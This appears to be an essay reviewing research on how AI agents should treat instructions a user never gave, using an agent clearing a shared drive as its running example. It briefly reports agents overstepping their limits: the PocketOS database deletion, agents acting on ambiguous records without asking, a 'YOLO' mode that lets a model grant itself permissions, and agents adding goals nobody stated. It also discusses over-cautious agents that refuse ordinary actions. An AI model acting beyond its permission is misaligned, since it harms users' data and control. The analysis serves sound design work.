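Alchourrón and Bulygin noticed that "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" can mean two things. If "permitted" means only that no rule forbids the action, the sentence is true by definition, and an agent that knows nobody has forbidden deleting the shared folder learns nothing more from it. If "permitted" means that some rule allows the action, the sentence is false whenever no rule either forbids or allows it. So the person's silence doesn't establish that whatever they haven't forbidden is allowed. Somebody has to adopt that as a further rule and give a reason for it.

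Criminal law has good reason to permit whatever it doesn't forbid, since citizens shouldn't be punished for something that was legal when they did it. An agent doesn't need that protection. It acts on behalf of the person who left out the prohibition, and that person suffers the loss if the agent does what they would have forbidden.

Still, the permissive rule, which lets the agent do whatever nobody has ruled out, is easy to understand and suits work on a disposable copy of the drive. On the real drive, it allows actions nobody was thinking about, such as deleting the backups. In the PocketOS case, an agent following this rule would have considered the call to the cloud provider allowed.

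### Convention

Convention is the simplest source of defaults. A business trip normally includes a flight home, and a folder called "temp" normally holds files that nobody needs for long. The person and the agent can both know these conventions, so the person can predict what the agent will assume.

But conventions vary from place to place, and the agent may not know which one applies. An American and a British colleague will read the date 03/04 differently. At an employment agency, a folder named "temp" may well contain the records of temporary staff.

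### What the person has left in place

Shah and colleagues proposed a source of defaults that is specific to the person. People have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives, so the state of the place reflects what they want. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it to avoid the vase in the middle of the room. Alice has been walking around the room for some time without breaking the vase, and most careless routes would have broken it, so she probably cares about it.

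Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers different preferences that Alice might have and works out how likely each would be to produce the room as the robot finds it:

P(present state | preferences) = sum of P(history | preferences) over all histories that end in the present state

The method calculates the probability of a history by applying the Boltzmann noise model to Alice's actions instead of to answers. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) makes the connection explicit by treating the present state as the person's implicit choice from all the states that were possible.

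For the shared drive, suppose the person has cleared out old files three times. Each time, there was a 50 per cent chance they would delete the shared folder if they didn't need it, and a 2 per cent chance if they did. An unneeded folder would have a 12.5 per cent chance of surviving all three rounds, and a needed one about 94 per cent. The folder's survival therefore raises the probability that it is off limits from 30 per cent to about 76 per cent. If the person has never cleared out anything, the folder would be there whether or not they needed it, so its presence doesn't change the probability.

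On their own, the inferred preferences tend to rate the present state as the best possible, which makes doing nothing look ideal. Shah and colleagues therefore add them to the reward for the task the person stated, and adjust the balance between the two. They compared the result with a robot that only follows its instructions, one that also avoids any change to its surroundings, and one that also avoids making situations unreachable, for example by breaking something. All the tests were in small simulated worlds.

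| Situation | Instructions only | Avoid change | Avoid the irreversible | Infer from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A toy train moves around and can be broken | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A basket of picked apples implies a task nobody stated | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A train needs a new battery, but nobody said so | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
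| A vase stands where Alice never walked | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that avoids change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. The battery test shows why avoiding change in general is different from knowing what the person wants. Using up a battery can't be reversed, but Alice had evidently been doing it to keep the train running.

The last row matters most for prohibitions. Alice would never have gone near that vase, so the fact that it was intact gave the robot no information about her wishes, and the robot walked straight into it. An agent on a shared drive is in a similar position whenever it can do something the person never could, such as removing thousands of files in a second. The state can also mislead when it results from neglect, as when a drive is nearly full because nobody cleared it out. Shah and colleagues acknowledge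 that their method makes unrealistic assumptions, including that the robot knows how its surroundings change on their own.

### What a language model has learned

A language model has been trained on many requests and people's reactions to the replies, so it can often guess what someone has left out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often it guesses right in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements, and programs and language models checked whether the outputs still met the ten left out. Yang and colleagues counted a requirement as guessed if at least 98 per cent of the outputs met it.

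By this strict standard, the models guessed 41.1 per cent of the unstated requirements. They guessed 70.7 per cent of those about format, because users want much the same things, such as a summary at the beginning. They guessed only 22.9 per cent of the requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as mentioning visas when a trip crosses a border. Many prohibitions are of that second kind, such as "Don't delete a folder if another team uses it".

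People also seem to specify the wrong things. The models guessed 65.2 per cent of the requirements from developers' existing prompts, so much of what those developers spelled out was unnecessary.

The guesses were also unstable. Results for unstated requirements varied more than twice as much between prompts as results for stated ones. When a newer model version replaced an older one, results fell by more than 20 per cent for 5.9 per cent of the unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48 per cent less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A user who relies on a default may get no warning that it has changed.

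Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem either. GPT-4o met 85 per cent of the requirements when a prompt contained 19 of them, compared with about 98.7 per cent across models given one requirement at a time. A program that chose which requirements to state improved results by 3.8 per cent, with prompts little more than half as long. This supports leaving obvious requirements to defaults and stating the rest. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones guessed more of the unstated requirements, so current models probably do better. The study also tested requirements that a human reviewer found important, rather than the wishes of actual users.

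In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested how well a language model could guess goals that a person hadn't stated. They generated 500 planning problems in five simple worlds. In each problem, an imaginary person wanted between two and six things but told a robot only some of them. The person was also wrong about a few facts, so the plan they had in mind wouldn't work. The model received the stated goals, the person's plan and both versions of the facts, and had to list everything the person wanted.

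The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, found between 44 and 75 per cent of the hidden goals, depending on the world, but it got the whole list exactly right much less often. In a second experiment, the models first questioned another language model, which knew the goals and played the person. The table shows how often two of the models got the whole list exactly right under the same wording of the task, as a percentage of the problems they finished.

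| World | Gemma, guessing | Gemma, after questions | Qwen, guessing | Qwen, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Serving snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped a lot with the blocks but hardly at all elsewhere. This doesn't show that guessing is as good as asking, because the simulated person sometimes gave false answers, such as saying that the robot's list of goals was already complete, and both models were fairly small.

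Wrong lists often contained goals the person didn't have. When they guessed, Gemma added at least one such goal to about 17 per cent of its lists, and Qwen to about 11 per cent. After the questions, these figures rose to 33 and 36 per cent respectively. On the shared drive, an invented goal such as "tidy up the folder names" could do more damage than a missed one, because the agent would act on it.

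No model asked a question unless told to. But the prompt in the first experiment asked for a final answer, so this is weak evidence of what the models would do in an ordinary conversation.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives defaults two strengths. Context alone can override a "guideline". For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override a "user-level" default, such as the one on truthfulness, because OpenAI doesn't want these defaults to drift without the user noticing. OpenAI writes defaults down, instead of having the model derive them from general principles each time, mainly to make the model's behaviour predictable.

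OpenAI wants the model to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule from an earlier version of the Model Spec, "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as a guideline. Since context can override a guideline, an obviously hurried user might get fewer questions.

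OpenAI expects an agent to fill in details itself while controlling side effects. It should avoid irreversible actions and nasty surprises, and keep its actions in proportion to the task. It has to balance this caution against finishing quickly, and OpenAI sets no fixed point at which it must ask. If it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the agent should lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant, which would help keep a "never touch Finance" instruction from March in force in June.

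Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives similar guidance. It says Claude should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, respect standards the user hasn't spelled out, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, it suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question and keep working in the meantime, or make clear, reversible choices. It says a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

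On the shared drive, an agent could follow both companies' advice by deleting the 50 GB of ordinary old files while it waits for an answer about the shared folder. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully behave that way.

### People the default doesn't suit

The main objection to this view is that a default which suits most people fails the others without anyone noticing. For an archivist, the oldest files may be the most valuable. An agent that assumes old files matter least deletes them and reports that it has freed 200 GB. Another user would be pleased to get the same report, and nothing in it shows the archivist that anything went wrong, so the loss may go undiscovered for months.

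The failures also fall on the same people. If a default suits 95 per cent of users, the other 5 per cent, including the archivist, get a bad result every time, while average satisfaction still looks excellent. Sikes and Sreedharan describe a milder case, in which someone asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent. The user always pays by credit card at the end of the month, but the chatbot takes the money from their current account at once and triggers overdraft fees.

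Stating assumptions is the usual answer, and it helps, but silence afterwards is weaker evidence than a "yes". Suppose the agent announces that it will delete the shared folder on Friday unless it hears otherwise. If the folder is off limits, the person will object only if they read the message, which has, say, a 60 per cent chance of happening. If they say nothing, the probability that the folder is off limits falls from 0.3 to about 0.15. A "yes" would have lowered it to 0.045, given the 10 per cent error rate used earlier. The person is also probably less likely to read a message that lists all 20 of the agent's assumptions than one that mentions only the two that could do harm.

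Correction can fail on the agent's side as well. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, a revised version of their work on open dialogue, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) observe that current agents often make confident assumptions early in a conversation and don't recover from them. Their system keeps a list of possible goals and passes even the unlikely ones to the part of the program that chooses the next action, so the agent can bring them up with the user. An agent that still had "this person values old files" on its list would be quicker to notice when the archivist mentioned a collection.

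Developers can also set different defaults for groups they can recognise. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) does this for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that their needs differ from adults'. Most unusual users don't belong to a recognisable group, so the agent has to learn about them one at a time. If the archivist objects, the agent should undo the deletion and ask whether old files are always worth keeping, so that it doesn't make the same assumption next month.

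## View five: treat what was not permitted as forbidden

On the fifth view, an agent should treat silence as a refusal, at least where a mistake would be permanent. Under its restrictive closure rule, whatever nobody has permitted is forbidden. The permissive rule would let the agent delete the folder shared with the other team, but the restrictive rule requires it to leave the folder alone until somebody permits the deletion.

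The main argument is that wrongly deleting a folder is worse than wrongly keeping it, because the person can still permit the deletion tomorrow but may never get a deleted folder back. Silence is also weak evidence of consent, since people seldom think to state prohibitions.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives this argument a mathematical form. Most learning methods let an agent try everything, on the assumption that later gains will make up for early mistakes. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent can abstain and get a result of 0, or act and get a result that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily bad. They prove that if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first situation it meets can have an infinite expected loss. They prefer that an agent not act when it has insufficient evidence.

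The law treats human agents similarly. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an American statement of agency law under which an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it. The paper proposes a similar standard for AI agents. Every act rests on assumptions, such as that a folder is empty, and the agent may act only if each assumption meets one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it holds, the user has settled the matter when asked, or the agent tells the user about the doubt while the act can still be undone. Silence about the shared folder meets none of these conditions.

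Taken literally, the restrictive rule would forbid the whole task, because the person asked the agent to free 200 GB without naming any file it may delete. The agent therefore has to treat what the request plainly implies as permitted. That probably includes deleting old files in ordinary folders, but not files in another team's folder.

Access controls apply the same rule to what an agent can reach. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system that blocks an agent from any part of a website or program that the user hasn't given it access to. An agent working in a browser sees the blocked areas marked with a cross, and one working through a software interface gets an error message.

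### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result that was available. An agent that doesn't know what the person wants can calculate the regret of each action under every possibility, note the largest figure, and choose the action for which that figure is smallest:

maximum regret of an action = largest value, over everything the person might want, of (best available result − result of the action)

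This is the minimax regret rule. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) points out that the statistician Leonard Savage suggested the rule but didn't endorse it.

As before, deleting the shared folder gains 1 if the person permits it and loses 100 if they don't, and leaving it alone yields 0.

| Action | Regret if deletion is permitted | Regret if the folder is off limits | Maximum regret |
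|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Leave it alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under this view, the agent leaves the folder alone, whatever the probability that it is off limits. An agent that maximises expected value would also leave it alone when that probability is 0.3, but would delete it if the probability fell below 1 in 101, or about 0.01. Two independent "yes" answers from someone who is wrong 10 per cent of the time reduce the probability from 0.3 to about 0.005, so the second agent would delete the folder and the first still would not.

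But minimax regret isn't always cautious. Suppose a good backup reduces the loss from a wrong deletion to 0.5. The maximum regret of deleting the folder is then 0.5, compared with 1 for leaving it, so the agent deletes it. It would do so even if the folder were 90 per cent likely to be off limits. An agent following the restrictive rule would still wait for permission, as would one following the maximin rule, which compares only the worst result of each action (here −0.5 for deleting and 0 for leaving).

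### Asking which side effects are allowed

An agent that keeps to what it knows is allowed may do its job badly, and one that asks about everything else will exhaust the user. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, combine the restrictive rule with a small number of well-chosen questions. Their method has five steps:

1. The agent sorts the features of its surroundings into those it knows it may change (free), those it knows it must not change (locked) and the rest (unknown).
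2. It treats the unknown features as locked and finds the best plan that changes only free ones.
3. It works out which unknown features could affect its choice of plan.
4. From these, it picks a limited number to ask about, using minimax regret.
5. The person says whether each one may change, and the agent follows the best plan that the answers allow.

In the paper's main example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving one of two boxes that might contain something fragile. A third box and another door are elsewhere in the building.

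For the third step, the robot assumes that every unknown feature is free. Its best plan would cross the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. It then assumes that the carpet is locked and plans again. The new plan moves a box and opens a door, so they are relevant too. The robot repeats this with other combinations of features locked until it finds no new relevant features.

The robot's best plan would leave the third box and the other door alone whatever the person said about everything else, so the robot can treat both as locked forever and lose nothing. Similarly, an agent freeing space on the shared drive needn't ask whether it may rename folders, because renaming them frees no space. If the target were only 50 GB, the agent wouldn't need to ask about the shared folder either, since deleting the ordinary old files would be enough.

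The fourth step is easiest to follow with figures. Suppose the person has lowered the target to 90 GB, and the agent may delete the 50 GB of ordinary old files. Suppose too that the drive turns out to hold 25 GB of meeting recordings and 10 GB of software installers, which nobody has mentioned. The agent can ask about only one thing. It imagines an opponent who chooses the person's wishes so as to make some other question look much better:

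maximum regret of a question = largest value, over rival plans, of (result of the rival plan − best result the agent can reach if the person permits only what the rival plan needs)

A rival plan may need no more permissions than the agent can ask for.

| The agent asks about | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| The shared folder (40 GB) | It must stay, but the recordings could have gone | 25 GB |
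| The recordings (25 GB) | They must stay, but the shared folder could have gone | 40 GB |
| The installers (10 GB) | They must stay, but the shared folder could have gone | 40 GB |

The agent therefore asks about the shared folder. If it could ask about two things, it would also ask about the recordings, which would reduce the maximum regret to 10 GB.

The agent uses regret only to choose what to ask. It deletes nothing without permission, however much space it might be giving up. Zhang and colleagues note that a rougher calculation of regret can therefore lead to a less useful question but can't make the agent unsafe.

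In tests on 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten randomly placed carpets, the method matched an exhaustive search and took less time. Its advantage over simpler ways of choosing which carpets to ask about was greatest when all ten were relevant and the robot could ask about four. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, a random choice did almost as well. An agent unsure about three folders on an office drive may as well ask about all three in one message.

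### When no plan is surely safe

The 2018 method improves a plan that the agent already knows to be safe. Sometimes no such plan exists, because every way to reach the goal changes something the person hasn't mentioned. The agent could do nothing, but that wouldn't help the person.

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) describes a robot that asks about one feature at a time until it has every permission that some plan needs, or until refusals have ruled out every plan. In the second case, it stops and tells the person that it can't reach the goal safely.

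The order in which an agent asks for permissions affects how many questions it needs. In one example, one plan needs permissions A and B, and the other needs A and C. The chance of a "yes" is 50 per cent for A and 60 per cent for each of the others. Starting with A takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both plans. Asking first about the permissions most likely to be granted takes 2.24.

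If the chance of permission were 90 per cent for A and 10 per cent each for B and C, the robot would do better to start with B and C, because the goal would probably be out of reach and refusals for both would prove it. This order takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 if the robot starts with A.

The method draws on work about irreducible infeasible sets, which are closely related to the minimal conflict sets described earlier. Here, though, the robot can't drop a restriction merely because doing so would make the problem solvable. It has to ask the person, who may refuse.

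In simulated rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, two quick ways of choosing the next question came close to the smallest possible average number of questions. Finding the best question took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, which is a long time for a person to wait.

With the original instructions for the shared drive, the agent wouldn't need to ask anything, because no answer about the shared folder could get it to 200 GB. It should report at once that the target can't be reached, and ask about the folder only after the person has changed one of the instructions.

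### Stopping once the worst case is small enough

An agent can also use maximum regret to decide when to stop asking questions. Regan and Boutilier apply it to a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each situation. People struggle to supply these numbers, so the system starts with a wide range for each one and asks questions like "Is this worth at least 5?" Either answer cuts a range in half. Even "I'm not sure" is informative, because it suggests the true value is close to the number in the question.

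After each answer, the system finds the plan with the smallest maximum regret and the rival plan that could outperform it by the most. It then asks about a reward that has a wide range of possible values and strongly affects how good one of those two plans is. It stops asking once the minimax regret is below a tolerance, written as δ in *RIGA* (2023). If δ is zero, the final choice is the best one for that person.

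In randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards, Regan and Boutilier's system had a nearly optimal plan after fewer than 50 questions. It needed fewer than 100 on average to prove that its plan was optimal. A larger problem, about sharing computing resources between two servers, had 900 unknown rewards. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 per cent of the rewards.

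It managed this without resolving most of its uncertainty. In the smaller problems, the ranges still had 68 per cent of their original total width at the end. Another strategy, which always asked about the widest range, cut the total to 16 per cent but reduced regret more slowly. This supports the earlier objection to choosing questions by information gain.

Choosing a product takes fewer questions than solving these planning problems. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, simulated customers choosing a rental car from about 61 billion possible configurations. Maximum regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in under 40 questions.

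Computers answered the questions in all these experiments. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used a different method to learn what real people want from a system for allocating donor hearts. Each participant answered about 40 questions, which seems reasonable for a transplant policy but excessive for tidying a drive.

Leaving the shared folder alone already has a maximum regret of only 1, so an agent with a tolerance of 2 would leave it without asking, while an agent with a tolerance of 0.5 would ask. The tolerance should therefore be low for a person who badly needs the space and high for someone who hates interruptions.

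### Tiny risks

A common objection to minimax regret is that it ignores probabilities. An agent that followed it strictly would refuse to delete the shared folder even if the chance that somebody needed it were one in a million. No number of "yes" answers would change this if all of them could be mistaken, because somebody might still need the folder.

One reply is that the agent's probabilities may be wrong. Suppose an agent assumes a 10 per cent error rate but is talking to the forgetful person described earlier. After two "yes" answers, it will calculate that deletion has an expected result of about 0.47, when the true figure is about −3.6. Braziunas and Boutilier recommend minimax regret when information about probabilities isn't easily available, which is often the case with a new user and an unfamiliar drive.

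The agent can also use probabilities to choose its questions while still refusing to act without permission, as in the 2020 method of Zhang and colleagues. If the agent's estimates are poor, it asks more questions than necessary, but it doesn't delete anything as a result.

Somebody still has to decide when a risk, such as a one-in-a-million chance of harm, is too small to count. *Sapien* (2026) argues that the agent can't work this out from the request alone. Whether an action within the task needs confirmation depends on how hard it is to undo and how much risk the user will tolerate. A company could set one limit for all its agents instead of leaving each agent to guess.

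### An agent that can't do anything

Almost every action changes something. Opening a file may update its last-opened date, and keeping a log uses storage space. If the list of permitted changes doesn't include these small ones, the agent can do almost nothing.

Zhao and colleagues measured a version of this problem. A user asked an agent to act on a record, such as a flight reservation under a certain name, when two records matched. The search tool showed one of them and reported that there were two. Across 36 fairly recent models, the agents went ahead without asking in 54 per cent of runs. Adding an instruction to do only what the user's words authorised cut this to 9 per cent, but it also made most of the agents at least 20 percentage points less likely to act when there was only one match and nothing was wrong. The newest Claude and GPT models never went ahead when the tool reported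 two matches, even without the added instruction.

Caution can also keep an agent from learning, because in Liaw and Plaut's model an agent that abstains never finds out what would have happened if it had acted. They prove that if every situation is far from anything familiar, no method can guarantee that the agent's average regret will shrink, and that the agent can do no better than always abstain. Their algorithm acts only in a region close to familiar cases and stops acting in any part of that region that proves harmful.

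*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can learn safely if it can consult a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. The agent's total regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than its working time, so it needs help less and less often. On the shared drive, a "no" about one team's folder would make the agent wary of other teams' folders too.

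There may be nobody to ask. *AC4A* lets the user decide in advance what happens when the system blocks something. The agent can ask for access or skip the step, or a language model can work out which permissions the agent needs and either submit them for approval or grant them itself. Letting the model grant permissions, a setting called "YOLO", gives up most of the protection, because someone could trick the model into granting too much. Asking the user can also fail, because people who see many requests may approve them out of habit.

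Permission can also be conditional. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a robot open a door as long as it closes the door again by the end. Similarly, an agent could have general permission to move files as long as it can put them all back. It could then clear the drive for the weekend while it waits for an answer about what to delete.

### Side effects that are not on the list

The questioning method needs a list of everything the agent might change. Zhang and colleagues assume that someone supplies this list and that the person understands it. An agent can treat a feature as unknown only if its model of the world includes that feature. If the model includes folders but not the shortcuts that point to them, the agent will move a folder with permission and break every shortcut to it.

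*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model doesn't include that harm. The paper proposes that the agent learn about such harm from people's feedback, or that people change the surroundings so that the agent does less damage. Feedback can't prevent the first instance of a harm, such as the first time an agent deletes a folder it should have kept.

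A list of permitted actions is more practical than a list of all possible effects. Whoever sets up the agent can allow it to read everything but delete only from three named folders, without imagining what might go wrong elsewhere. At PocketOS, such a limit on the agent's access could have blocked the call that deleted the database, even though nobody had thought to prohibit it. The limit wouldn't prevent unforeseen damage inside the three folders, but it would confine the damage to them.

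### A mistaken "yes"

Under the restrictive rule, the agent's safety depends on the person's answers. Once someone says that the shared folder may be removed, the agent moves it to the free list and doesn't consider it again. Regan and Boutilier left mistaken answers to future work, and Campigotto and colleagues judged the standard regret-based methods unsuitable for people whose feedback is inaccurate and inconsistent. Access policies have the same problem. *Sapien* acknowledges that if a user asks an agent to delete the wrong file, its policy provides no reason to block the deletion.

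Later methods tolerate some error. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) allows for inconsistent answers when it calculates regret. In its simulations, the results got only slightly worse when the errors were larger or smaller than the method assumed. Zilberstein and colleagues allow a margin of error, so "I prefer the first" means only that the first option isn't much worse than the second. The margin accounts for mistakes when the options are close, but not for answers from someone who misread the question.

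Questions chosen by regret may also be easier to answer, because their options tend to differ a lot in value. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) reports that simulated users answered such questions correctly with an average probability of 0.94, higher than for questions chosen to reduce uncertainty. But those users erred mainly on close calls, whereas real people also make slips. Even at that rate, about one "yes" or "no" in 17 would be wrong.

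The agent can accept a "no" immediately, because a mistaken "no" only leaves 40 GB on the drive. Before it acts on a "yes" to something irreversible, it can check independently, for example by reading the access log.

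## View six: some answers are made up in the asking

On the sixth view, the person's aim often doesn't exist until the agent asks about it, whereas the first five views all assume it already exists. The person responsible for the shared drive may never have compared losing old Finance files with losing recent work. If the agent asks which they would rather lose, they will probably answer, but they may form the preference while answering.

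Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) introduces this idea with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. A noise model assumes that people are like the first umpire, in that they already have values and report them with some error. The evidence Slovic reviews fits the third umpire better, at least for choices that are important, complex or unfamiliar.

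### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence comes from a gambling experiment. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets and rate how strongly they preferred each choice. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

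Someone with a stable preference should put the higher price on the bet they chose. The table shows the results for six pairs of bets, as percentages of all answers.

| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the riskier bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one 83 per cent of the time. This is called a preference reversal. They rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed them as when they didn't, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

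Random slips can't explain the pattern either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a noise model in which a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and makes errors at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. To fit the table, p × (1 − p) would have to be about 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches at p = 0.5. At that value, the two kinds of mismatch would be equally common whatever the error rates, but one was almost 14 times as common as the other.

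Lichtenstein and Slovic think people process the same information differently in the two tasks. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the poor odds. They have no such starting point when they choose, so the odds count for more.

The effect persisted when the stakes were real. In another experiment, 14 students received long instructions, went through three rounds of choosing and pricing bets, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel for money. Six of them reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the study in Las Vegas. Of the gamblers there who chose the safer bet in a typical pair, 87 per cent put a higher price on the other. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, then ran experiments designed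 to discredit the finding and found reversals too.

A defender of noise models could reply that people have a true preference, which they reveal when they choose but distort when they name a price. A better noise model could correct that systematic error, but its builder would need to know which answer is distorted, and the answers alone don't show that. Slovic describes a problem about two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4 per cent of their answers implied the same choice. It is hard to say which group reported its real view of what a life is worth.

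An agent on the shared drive could meet the same difficulty. It could ask for a choice ("Which would you rather lose, the old Finance files or the recent work?") or for an amount ("How many gigabytes of Finance files would you give up to save 110 GB of recent work?"). The two answers might imply opposite preferences even if neither is a mistake.

### Unranked but not equal

Sometimes a person has no preference to report even after careful thought. Decision theorists call someone's preferences incomplete if, for some pair of options, the person neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

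Incompleteness is easy to mistake for indifference, since in both cases the person won't pick a side. The small-improvement argument shows the difference. Ruth Chang (2015), in *Featured Philosopher*, imagines someone who could become an investment banker or a graphic artist and finds neither job better than the other. Then the bank adds $500 a month to its offer. If the two jobs had been exactly equal, the extra money would make banking the better choice. But the person may still find neither better, even though the improved banking job clearly beats the original one. The argument has four steps:

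1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, because anything better than A would then be better than B.

The last step relies on the rule that if one option is better than a second, and the second is equal to a third, then the first is better than the third. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) prove in *Small amendment arguments* that the argument is valid exactly when preferences obey this rule. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* objects that someone who would rather give up this kind of consistency than completeness has no reason to accept the conclusion.

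Another objection is that people in such cases have a ranking but don't know it. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), replies with a case about taste. Someone may find that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of jasmine tea, and that a slightly more fragrant tea tastes better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. They have tasted all three, and nobody else is better placed to say what they like, so it's unclear what they could be ignorant of. This seems persuasive for drinks, but less so for careers, where people can be badly wrong about how a job would suit them. Chang also grants that the argument alone doesn't rule out the possibility that "better" is simply vague.

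An agent could adapt the test. Suppose the person can't choose between losing 110 GB of old Finance files and losing 110 GB of recent work. The agent can ask again, reducing the Finance loss to 105 GB. Someone who was indifferent would now give up the Finance files.

One small improvement can't rule out near-equality, though. In the simulations by Lee and colleagues, a person reports no preference whenever two values differ by less than a threshold δ. If δ is 1 and A, B and A+ are worth 0, 0.5 and 1.2, the person will prefer A+ to A but report no preference in the other two comparisons, as in Chang's example. An improvement worth more than 2δ can't produce this pattern under this rule. So if the person still can't decide when the Finance loss has fallen to 60 GB, near-equality becomes a poor explanation.

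### What a question can do to the answer

No noise model can recover a view that the person hasn't formed. Suppose someone has no settled view about 25 GB of meeting recordings and says "keep them" about half the time they are asked. The Boltzmann model can fit these answers only if the person hardly cares what happens to the recordings or answers at random. In fact, they may care a great deal about both the recordings and the storage space.

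Consistent answers can mislead too. Lichtenstein and Slovic published an interview with one of the roulette players, who had chosen the safer bet in all three rounds. He had priced that bet at 400 points each time, and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. Anyone who had asked him only to choose would have thought he firmly preferred the safer bet, while anyone who had asked only for prices would have thought he firmly preferred the riskier one.

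A forced choice can also create a prohibition that the person never held. Suppose the target is 75 GB, and the agent asks a yes-or-no question about whether it may delete the recordings. The person has never thought about it and says "no" to be safe. Under the fifth view, the agent treats the recordings as permanently off limits. The ordinary old files and the installers come to only 60 GB, so the agent has to report failure or ask to delete the folder shared with the other team, which may matter far more than the recordings. A cautious "no" loses no data, but treating it as a permanent rule can lead the agent to a worse option.

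### Helping without deciding

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, draw on this research to argue more broadly that AI systems shouldn't simply aim to satisfy a person's preferences, because people build those preferences out of reasons and values, and keep changing them. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates each option by several standards, weighs those standards against one another as far as they can, and then acts. The second stage may leave some options unranked. A single score for each option hides this, so they recommend representations that can show it, such as a range of values.

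They would have an assistant accept that some choices are hard and help the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better. The agent would then handle the recordings differently in four ways.

The agent would describe a case and its consequences instead of asking for a rule. For example, it might say, "If I delete the recordings, you reach 75 GB today, but nobody can replay last year's meetings. If I keep them, I need 15 GB from somewhere else."

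The agent would offer "I can't decide" as an answer, separate from "I don't mind" and "I don't know". More facts may not help someone who can't decide, so the agent should keep both options open, for instance by moving the recordings to other storage.

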